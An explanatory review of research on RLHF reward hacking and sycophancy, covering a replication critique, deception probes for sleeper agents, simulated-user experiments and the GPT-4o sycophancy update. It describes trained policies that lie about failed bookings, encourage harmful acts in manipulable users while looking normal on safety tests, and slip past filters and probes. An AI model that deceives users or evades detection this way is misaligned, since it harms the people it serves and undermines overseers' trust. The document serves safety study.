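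To see how much the missing text mattered, Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. This contradicts the critique's claim that the missing text alone caused that pattern. Llama 2 or the old prompts must have contributed, but they did not test these separately. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, on an academic budget.

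The new prompts may also have made cheating harder. They describe a checker that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word, and they instruct the reward model to distrust quotations that don't. Invented evidence had helped fool the human readers.

The replication also did not repeat the human study. This matters because the original paper's main finding was that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A policy whose accuracy stays near chance can still learn to write more convincing arguments, and a graph of its accuracy would not show this. The corrected run is good evidence that a policy with access to the story would learn to answer better, but it doesn't show how often people would accept that policy's remaining wrong answers.

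Chandna and colleagues reran only the reading task with the general reward model. They expect the same problem in the task-specific setting, because that reward model was not trained on the stories either, even during its initial training. For programming, they found that the code cut off roughly 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense code, which would explain part of the loss of readability. They would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the programming result.

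In the original paper, correctness rose when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, which also fits poorly with the strongest version of the critique. If those runs used the same shortened stories, the policy must have found some way to distinguish right options from wrong ones, perhaps because the wrong ones tend to be worded differently.

### The original team's reply

The forum version of the critique includes a reply from the original team. They say they deliberately used flawed reward models to simulate flawed supervision. They did not prompt, fine-tune or reward the policy to deceive people, and they consider the reward models' flaws different enough from human weaknesses that fooling people was still unintended. They add that intention is a matter of degree.

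The original team argues that withholding the story represented a person with no time to check a long text, and that earlier debate experiments had also kept the text from judges. Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in those experiments had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. The original team defends the shortened stories by replying that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. That explains why the team might have cut the stories, but Llama 2 could have handled more than eight times as much text as the policy received.

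Chandna and colleagues also complain that the paper never mentions these choices. That is not quite right, because an appendix table lists the reward models' inputs without the story. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy saw part of it, so readers could not have worked out the actual setup.

The original paper had contrasted its approach with studies that use "brittle rewards designed to be hacked", but the reply calls the work a model organism, meaning a model deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it, and describes some of the reward flaws as synthetic. On that account, the two-test script is a planted bias, and the experiment needs the same evidence of transfer to human raters as any other with a scripted annotator. There is some evidence for programming, where the script came from a study of human behaviour, its verdicts correlated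 with people's, and people accepted more of the policy's wrong programs after training. For reading, people also accepted more wrong answers, even though they had the full story. But the reward models there lacked information that a real rater would normally have, so it is much less certain that training on real raters would have produced the same policy.

### A detector that stopped working

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a detector built for deliberately trained deception would flag their policy's wrong programs. The detector is a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text). Anthropic introduced it in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), where the sleeper agents were models that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security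 holes when it gave 2024.

To build the probe, the Anthropic team paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They recorded the activations at the end of each text and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction, d. For a new prompt with activations a, the score is d · a, and a high score indicates that the model is about to write insecure code. The probe's AUROC was 99.3%, which means that a random prompt that triggers insecure code would score higher than a random harmless one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

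Wen and colleagues adapted this method, tried a small neural network in place of the single direction, and searched for the best settings. Even the best version did little better than chance on their policy. They conclude that unintended misleading behaviour can differ inherently from the deliberate kind, and that detectors should not be judged on the deliberate kind alone.

The two tests differed in other ways, though. The Anthropic probe uses only the prompt to predict whether the model is about to misbehave, while the adapted probe was used to classify finished programs as right or wrong. The sleeper agents also seem to have been easy to detect, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The Anthropic team warned that the signal might be a by-product of how they had planted the behaviour.

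A model that writes a wrong program is also not necessarily lying. A deception probe can work only if the model represents its output as false, and a 7-billion-parameter model may not know that its program fails on large inputs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that such examples are lacking. The problem extends to models deliberately trained to lie. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents new evidence that these models may not hold the beliefs they are supposedly lying about.

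A probe can also fail because of the examples used to build it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) rewarded models for reporting a secret 0 or 1 truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe built only from conversations with allies ranked the two values almost exactly backwards on conversations with rivals, with an AUROC of 0.006. The true value and the expected answer are always the same with allies, so those examples can't show which of the two the probe detects. A probe built from both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000. The prompt stated the secret value outright, which makes this a much easier case than a faulty program, and the first probe's score was reversed rather than near chance. Still, the result shows that a probe's failure does not prove that the information is missing from the model.

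Detectors also transfer poorly from one kind of deliberate lie to another. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes results from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers. On its questions about hazardous knowledge, only a probe trained on Liars' Bench detected the lies. The failure on the programming policy may therefore have had little to do with whether anyone intended the behaviour.

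The critique mostly does not affect the measurement, because the detector was tested on programs, where the training setup had fewer faults. However, where the code cut off part of a problem description, the policy could not have known about the missing requirements, and a probe would have found no such knowledge. The critique casts more doubt on the interpretation. If the programming reward had a planted flaw, the test compared two kinds of engineered behaviour, and we cannot infer from it how well detectors would work on behaviour that was not engineered.

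Later tests have had the same problem. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examines whether probes can detect deception when nobody has told the model to deceive. To create test cases, the researchers still had to fine-tune two models on wrong answers to harmful mathematics questions.

### Matching what the evaluators can see

In the reading task, the people and models involved all worked from different information.

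| Who | What they had |
|---|---|
| People whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model | Arguments, a tool for verifying quotations and no time limit, but not the full story |
| Policy in training | The first 480 or so tokens of the story |
| Reward models scoring the policy | The question, the options and the policy's answer and argument |
| Human evaluators in the final study | The full story, for three minutes |

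Neither the original reward models nor the one in the corrected run is a good stand-in for the study's human evaluators. The original models had no way to check quotations against the story, so the policy could invent them during training without being caught. Even a hurried person can search the story for a quotation and may find that it isn't there. The reward model in the corrected run could process the whole story, while a person with three minutes can read about a fifth of it.

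The reward model would match human raters more closely if it saw only about as much text as a person could read in the time, or roughly 1,000 tokens. The choice of text matters too, since people are likely to look for the part of the story that the argument mentions. The experimenter could then give people and the reward model the same real and invented quotations and compare which ones each accepts. That would test whether they make the same errors on the weakness that the policy is likely to exploit. For hindsight ratings, which people give after seeing how advice turned out, the simulated annotator would also need to see the outcome.

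The programming script came closer to this standard because, like the human evaluators, it ran a few simple tests on the finished program, but only the evaluators could also read the code.

The reading experiments also never gave the policy the full story while giving the reward model only part of it. In the original setup neither had enough of the story, and in the corrected run both had all of it. Giving only the policy the full story would be closer to a capable system with hurried raters. The policy could then score well either by giving the right answer or by arguing well for the wrong one, and the experiment would show which it learned to do.

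## Simulated users of whom a few can be manipulated

The policies in Wen and colleagues' experiment had no information about the people who would judge them, so they could learn only tricks that worked on evaluators in general. A public chatbot often has a lot of information about the person rating it, because people describe themselves in conversation and some products store what they say. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a policy trained on users' ratings would learn to behave badly only towards the people who rewarded it for doing so. The paper calls these people gameable users, meaning that harmful or deceptive behaviour can lead them to give positive feedback. All the users in its experiments were language models.

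### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues set up four kinds of conversation and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 128,000 different openings for them. The policy in most runs was Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. The same model also played the user, except in the advice conversations, where the researchers found it unrealistic and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

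| Conversation | Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user feels drawn to something harmful, such as drinking or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, then may do it and rate the chatbot afterwards | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
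| Politics | The user's question gives away a political leaning | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The simulated user rated the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and discarded the rest. They then trained the chatbot with KTO, a method that learns from individual good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs of answers to the same question. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

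In the first experiments, every simulated user could be manipulated. Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all conversations, apart from some in the advice setting, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a gambling problem who was considering selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. Training also increased harmful behaviour in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

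The four settings depend on different human weaknesses. In the booking conversations, the user can't see the error, and no real customer could either. In the therapy conversations, the user has to like being encouraged to drink or steal, and many people who go to a therapist would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues agreed that making every therapy user gameable was unrealistic, so they repeated that experiment with a mixture of gameable and non-gameable users.

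Even when only 2% of the users could be manipulated, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the policy scored about the same as it had before training. Reading its reasoning might not have exposed the problem either. When the researchers had a policy trained with 10% manipulable users write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good.

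### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing this. One was to mix ordinary safety data, from HH-RLHF and a similar dataset, into every round of training. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the policy's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the policy had become safer.

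The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking conversations, it stopped the policy from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The policy instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter left most of these conversations in the training data, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the policy still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

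The booking result depends on the simulated customer, who gave a rating within two exchanges, never discovering the lie. A real traveller would learn at the airport, at the latest, that they had no ticket, and might then give a thumbs down or stop using the product. A traveller who was talked out of a trip would find it harder to discover the manipulation, so that part of the result may carry over better to people.

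### When differences between users protect them

Suppose 20% of users prefer flattery and 80% prefer honesty, each with log-odds of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each user picks their preferred kind of answer 73% of the time. The table shows how often users would prefer a policy's answer to the other kind.

| Policy | Users who like flattery (20%) | Users who like honesty (80%) | All users |
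|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters everyone | 73% | 27% | 36% |
| Honest with everyone | 27% | 73% | 64% |
| Gives each user what they like | 73% | 73% | 73% |

If the policy can't tell users apart, it does best by giving everyone honest answers, which a reward model fitted to the pooled choices would score 0.57 points higher than flattering ones. If it can tell them apart, it gains nine points of approval by flattering the 20% who like flattery, and the others still get honest answers.

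When only 2% of users prefer flattery, a policy that identifies these users and flatters only them raises overall approval from 72.2% to 73.1%, a gain that a developer would hardly notice. But in a conversation with one of those users, switching from honesty to flattery still raises the chance of approval from 27% to 73%. A smaller minority gives the policy fewer examples to learn from, but the incentive in each one is just as strong.

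Pooling doesn't always protect the minority, even when the policy treats everyone alike. If the 20% chose flattery 95% of the time and the others chose honesty only 57% of the time, flattery would win 53% of the pooled comparisons, and the policy would flatter everyone. Pooling offers no protection against a weakness that everyone has, such as being unable to see a booking error. Quality checks that look for raters who disagree with the others would also miss it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes this point about biases that paid raters share.

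Paid raters have one protection that users lack. Williams and colleagues point out that a policy normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. The main exception is when annotators hold the conversations themselves and so reveal something about who they are. The 2% result is therefore mainly a warning about training on users' ratings, and is much weaker evidence about the labelling process that Ouyang and colleagues used.

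### The cue was planted too

To target someone, a policy needs evidence about who they are, and in the main experiment the researchers supplied it through a written background for each user. They had Claude give the gameable users traits implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and give the others traits implying that they made their own decisions. The experiment therefore made some users gameable and also gave the policy a reliable sign of which ones they were.

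In the mixed-rater example, when the two groups feel equally strongly, flattery raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to like it. If 20% of users like flattery, a cue has to be more than four times as common among them as among the others to justify flattering the user. If 2% do, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common. A written note that the user is gullible can be that strong a cue, but a turn of phrase or a worried tone may not be.

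Williams and colleagues worried that the word "gullible" made gameable users too easy to identify, so they tried other cues, this time with half of the users gameable. In one version, the backgrounds differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target the gullible ones. The researchers suggest that describing users as gullible may have made the model more careful at first. A cue therefore has to be reliable, as colour perfectly was here, but it doesn't have to look like a weakness.

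Another version removed the backgrounds and gave both groups identical opening messages, so the policy could learn about users only from their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. This is the most realistic of the tests, but it doesn't show that targeting would work for a small minority. With equal groups, 79% of the users who received harmful advice were gameable. If only 2% of users were gameable and the policy were no better at recognising them, that figure would be 7%. The policy would then lose more approval from the other 93% of recipients than it gained from the gameable ones, unless gameable users felt much more strongly than the others. Williams and colleagues expect the policy's behaviour to change with the proportion of gameable users.

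They acknowledge other unrealistic features. The booking tool always fails, and users in the advice conversations are happier with the chatbot after doing something harmful. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it is. They argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users give this kind of feedback. That seems a modest assumption, since some people do want approval for bad decisions. But the 2% result also requires those people to be recognisable from what the chatbot has been told.

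The researchers didn't test real users, because repeatedly deploying and retraining a policy would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. They cite Wen and colleagues' human study as support and call it a conservative estimate because, they argue, annotators should be harder to exploit than users. But the policies in that study had no information about individual evaluators, so it can't support the claim about targeting.

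### Eleven more models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted the therapy, advice and political conversations and trained 11 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users in each setting were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model behaved towards gameable users than towards the others.

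In the therapy conversations, larger models targeted gameable users less (rank correlation with size −0.84). In the advice and political conversations, larger models targeted them more (0.81 and 0.72). In the therapy setting, the model was told that it was a therapist and that the user was easily influenced, while in the other two settings it had to infer from the user's writing how easily influenced they were. Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to resemble the therapy one. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and greater targeting. The pattern came close to the one in the therapy setting only after they also added descriptions of the users and removed the differences in writing style.

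The researchers conclude that larger models are better at responding to an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but also better at detecting and exploiting an approval-seeking tone. Real users seldom come with an explicit warning, so the advice and political results are probably more relevant. However, the writing-style cue was planted too. The original messages varied so little in how much they sought approval, or how entrenched their politics seemed, that the researchers had a language model rewrite some of them to create a contrast. The models tested were also small and mostly from 2023 and 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

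The training method also mattered. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same message, in this case five. A model that almost never encourages drinking will rarely do so in any of the five, and training can't reinforce an answer that never appears. The 2024 experiment instead trained on the best-rated conversations from a pool of 160, so one unusual harmful answer could be included. Safety training seems to keep such answers rare. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training targeted gameable users in the therapy setting about as much as the smallest safety-trained models did.

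To check their measure of harm, the three researchers rated 150 answers without seeing the scores from GPT-4.1-mini, the model that judged harm in the experiment. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.79 between the model and the researchers, and 0.81 among the researchers. The model ranked the answers much as they did, but on average it rated the therapy and advice answers somewhat less harmful.

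This supports the claim that the trained models became more harmful, but it does not test the simulated users. A different model, Llama 3.1 8B, played the users and supplied the ratings used to train the policies. Eshuijs and colleagues compared its ratings only with those of another language model and found poor agreement, which they attribute to how subjective user satisfaction is. They call it an open question whether their findings hold for real human feedback. Neither experiment compared the ratings used for training with ratings from people in the same conversations.

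### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user ratings affecting a real product came a few months after the first of these experiments. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

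OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

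The episode supports the claim that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make a chatbot more sycophantic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and has not published a comparison with the same update without the ratings. It also called its explanation an early assessment.

The warning signs were also much like those in the simulation. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically. A small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on the same kind of short-term approval that had helped cause it.

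The difference is that users in general noticed the new behaviour, and OpenAI decided within days that it was unacceptable. A policy that flattered only 2% of users would have been much harder to notice. As for personal information, OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### How people rate sycophantic answers

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) measured people's ratings directly in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people read about a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, along with an AI answer that either sided with the narrator or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set to be sycophantic for only some of them.

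In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more, and were more willing to use it again. After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale for how convinced they were that they had been right, and about half a point lower for willingness to make amends. Each participant saw only one kind of answer, as users normally do when they give a thumbs up, so these ratings resemble product feedback more closely than side-by-side comparisons would.

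We can't tell from an average whether a few people liked sycophancy a lot or many liked it a little. In the live experiment, the gap in rated quality was 0.46 points. Everyone might have scored slightly higher, or a fifth of people might have scored 2.3 points higher while the rest didn't change. Cheng and colleagues found that personality, demographics and attitudes to AI made almost no difference to how far sycophancy shifted people's views of the conflict, and they conclude that anyone can be susceptible. If the same is true of ratings, a policy would gain by flattering nearly everyone and would have little need to pick out a gullible minority.

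Ratings from a deployed chatbot show a similar pattern in more serious cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify conversations on Claude.ai, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf, or lead the user to act against their own values. This part of the study covered over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs up than conversations overall.

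Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, which suggests that they hadn't noticed it was false. But ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had written and then regretting it. Real users can therefore give a chatbot a low rating once they see the harm, which the simulated booking customers never had the chance to do.

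These figures don't show that users liked the harmful part of a conversation. Each rating covered the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a better answer. Users who chose to leave a rating may also differ from those who didn't. The researchers did find the same pattern across conversation topics.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would favour this behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers of this kind, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected among them with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection changed the share of harmful answers little. Users' raw thumbs ratings therefore seem to favour harmful answers more than this reward model does, which fits OpenAI's account that its main reward signal had been limiting the effect of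 user ratings.

### From biased ratings to a biased policy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a bias in people's ratings makes a policy more sycophantic. Take a question that contains a user's mistaken belief. Some of the model's possible answers endorse the belief and others correct it. For each pairing of an endorsing answer with a correcting one, calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer. Then average these over the answers the model tends to give before reinforcement learning:

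B = average of ln [P(endorsing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred)]

If B is positive and raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, endorsing answers score higher on average, and light training makes them more common. The size of the increase also depends on how often the model endorsed the belief before training. If endorsing answers score one point higher and training multiplies their odds by e, or about 2.7, a model that endorsed the belief 50% of the time will do so 73% of the time after training, while one that endorsed it 1% of the time will rise to 2.7%.

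Training can make endorsement rarer even when raters usually prefer it. Suppose the model has ten equally likely ways of endorsing a belief and one way of correcting it. Raters prefer nine of the endorsing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so crude that they prefer it only 1% of the time. Endorsing answers win 54% of comparisons, yet B is −0.09 because the crude answer loses so heavily. Very light training would therefore make endorsement slightly rarer, but stronger training would make it more common because the model would drop the crude answer and keep the other nine. Shapira and colleagues show more generally that the direction of the effect can change as training gets stronger.

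The researchers also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the user's mistake and 64 correcting it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several ordinary answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the rest. This confirms that the difference in average scores predicts how selecting answers by score changes sycophancy. It doesn't show that human raters caused the reward models to favour the endorsing answers, since reward models also make errors that raters don't.

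The formula helps to explain the 2% experiment because B can differ from one message to the next. If a message reveals that the user likes flattery, and that same user gives the rating, B is positive for that message even if it is negative for almost all other users' messages. The same training then makes the policy more flattering in one conversation and more honest in another. The policy only has to learn which responses get high ratings after which messages, and doesn't need a plan to find vulnerable people. However, the theory assumes unlimited data, and a real developer may have too few ratings from a small group for the policy to learn this.

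Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. Someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to like an answer that shares it, while a separate rater may know better. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users always come from the person who asked. If they are right, simulations of user feedback should use stronger biases than those measured in studies of paid raters. Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture by having users and independent raters judge the same answers.

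Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty relies on a detector that can recognise when an answer endorses a false belief, and they warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. In the simulated booking conversations, the policy similarly learned to mislead users in a way that the filter mostly missed.

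### Looking for targeting in deployed chatbots

The evidence from people supports the simulation's assumption that users reward agreement, and the GPT-4o episode suggests that training on their ratings can make a model agree with them more. None of these studies shows a deployed chatbot learning from ratings to single out the users who are easiest to manipulate.

In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. The more vulnerable the user, the more often the conversation carried a risk of distorting their beliefs, judgments or actions. This pattern doesn't establish that the model targets vulnerable users, because it would also arise if they asked more often for reassurance or for someone to decide for them. Sharma and colleagues found that users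 in the risky conversations commonly sought the validation or instructions they received. The study also didn't compare how a model treated vulnerable users before and after it was trained on ratings.

That comparison would be the most direct test. A developer could send the same messages to the model from before and after training, attach different users' stored details, and check whether the answers differ more between users after training. Williams and colleagues compared a trained policy's answers to nearly identical simulated users, but for a deployed chatbot only the company has both versions and the stored details. It would have to use real profiles, since the experiment with favourite colours suggests that a policy might respond to a detail nobody would think to test. Until a company does this, the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that targeting doesn't happen, because the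 policy trained with 2% gameable users also looked normal on standard tests.

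## Simulated customers and users checked against real participants

In the simulated booking conversations, customers rated the chatbot before they could find out that they had no ticket. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this timing matters. They trained shopping assistants on the choices of a simulated customer, who judged the service either immediately or after learning how the purchase had turned out. They then had real people shop with the assistants. In 2026, other researchers compared simulated customers and chatbot users with real ones on a larger scale.

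### Ratings before and after the outcome

Each customer in the shopping simulation needs a product with one particular feature and chooses among three. Only the assistant has the list of features, so the customer has to ask about them before deciding whether to buy one. Llama 3.1 70B, a large Meta model, played a customer who visited two shops and picked the one with the better service. In one version, it picked a shop straight after deciding what to buy. In the other, it first learned whether the products it had bought had the feature it needed. The researchers trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 of these choices.

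They also measured how much the customer benefited. Buying a product without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest scores 1.

One simulated customer needed the cheapest 8K television available. The shop had two, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third television at $1,010 with no listed resolution. The assistant trained on immediate choices claimed that the $1,010 television was also 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained on hindsight choices recommended the $1,438 one, for a benefit of 1. In another example, where none of the televisions had 8K resolution, the immediate-choice assistant claimed that two did, while the hindsight assistant correctly said that none did.

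When the researchers trained Llama 2 7B with PPO on immediate choices, the simulated customers' average satisfaction rose to about 4.9 out of 5, but their average benefit fell to −0.71. The lowest possible benefit from a purchase is −1, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought something without the feature they needed. Training on hindsight choices gave an average benefit of 0.18.

Hindsight removes the reward for a false claim about the product the customer buys, but not for leaving out a better product. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which was available for $770 or $950. The hindsight assistant presented the $950 model as the only suitable one. The customer then learned that it did have adjustable racks, so they had no reason to complain about the extra $180.

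### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific and gave each of them one of ten shopping tasks. Half used a Llama 3 8B assistant trained on immediate choices, and the other half used one trained on hindsight choices. Participants picked questions from a short menu, read prewritten answers, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction. After this first rating, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

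| Measure | Trained on immediate choices | Trained on hindsight choices |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

The main prediction held. The two groups were about equally satisfied at first, although people using the immediate-choice assistant had benefited much less. That group's first ratings did not correlate significantly with how much they had benefited, and their satisfaction fell by more than a point when they learned the outcome.

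The assistant learned from a simulated customer to make false claims, and these claims also worked on people. This is probably because the claims relied on missing information rather than a quirk of the simulation, as with the hidden booking error.

Other parts of the simulation remain unconfirmed. Nobody in the human study used an untrained assistant, so we can't tell whether training on immediate choices made people more satisfied, as it did the simulated customers. People also seem to have been harder to please, with an average satisfaction of 3.74 against the simulated customers' 4.9, although the simulated figure comes from a different Llama model and training method. The menu gave participants no way to ask for proof, and they weren't spending their own money.

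The researchers also checked the simulated customer's choices directly by showing each of ten pairs of shops to 30 people. For every pair, the majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer. This is high label agreement, but with only ten pairs, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 70%. Taking the majority also hides how much the 30 people disagreed with one another.

### Human customers on τ-bench

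The shopping experiment limited participants to a few fixed questions. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) let people write their own messages. The study used τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. In each task, the customer gets written instructions, such as to return an air purifier, and the agent must follow company policy and use software tools to update a database. A program then checks whether the database matches the expected state. Normally a language model plays the customer.

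The researchers had 451 people play the customer instead, and collected conversations from three people for each of 165 tasks. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, so only the customer changed.

To measure how closely each simulator resembled people, they averaged six scores into a User-Sim Index (USI):

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + 100(1 − MAE)] / 6

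The first four scores compare behaviour: communication style (D1), how customers give information (D2), how they ask for and express clarity (D3), and how they react to errors (D4). Each is an average over several measures, such as the share of messages containing a polite word. If the simulator's value on a measure is M and the human value is H, the score for that measure is 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H), which is 100 when the values are equal. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's contained a polite word, which gives a score of 48.

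ECE, the expected calibration error, compares how often the agent succeeded with simulated customers and with human ones. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, took the gap in success rates at each level, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average difference between the simulator's survey ratings and people's ratings of the same conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

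Groups of people compared with one another had an index of 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The table shows some of the differences for GPT-4o.

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In the air purifier task, the agent asked for a name and postcode. The human customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", gave further details when asked, and finished after eight messages. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said without being asked that it didn't remember the order number, and finished after three messages. In another task, when the agent found the wrong flight reservation, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something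 else the agent could do.

The index's behavioural scores compare averages, a weakness that matters for exploitation. A simulator that is polite in 15% of messages would match people's politeness even if every simulated customer behaved identically. Among real customers, the same average could come from a few very polite people and many curt ones.

### Success rates and survey ratings

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated customers who provide everything the agent needs and stay patient when it makes mistakes. The agent succeeded less often with the four simulators trained to imitate people than it did with real people. The researchers think this is because those models were poor at following the detailed instructions, not because they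 were more realistic.

Some of the inflation may come from how τ-bench marks success. Of the conversations that the program marked as failures, people judged 70.6% successful. A person who accepts a different solution, or forgets one of the instructions, may leave satisfied even though the database is in an unexpected state. A language model that follows the instructions exactly is less likely to do this. The agent would then seem to do worse with people even if they were no harder to help.

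*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. The simulated customers overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but understated it on the hardest ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved the success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulations matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well. A developer who subtracted a fixed amount from the simulated success rate to correct for inflation would therefore still misjudge the agent for some tasks and some customers.

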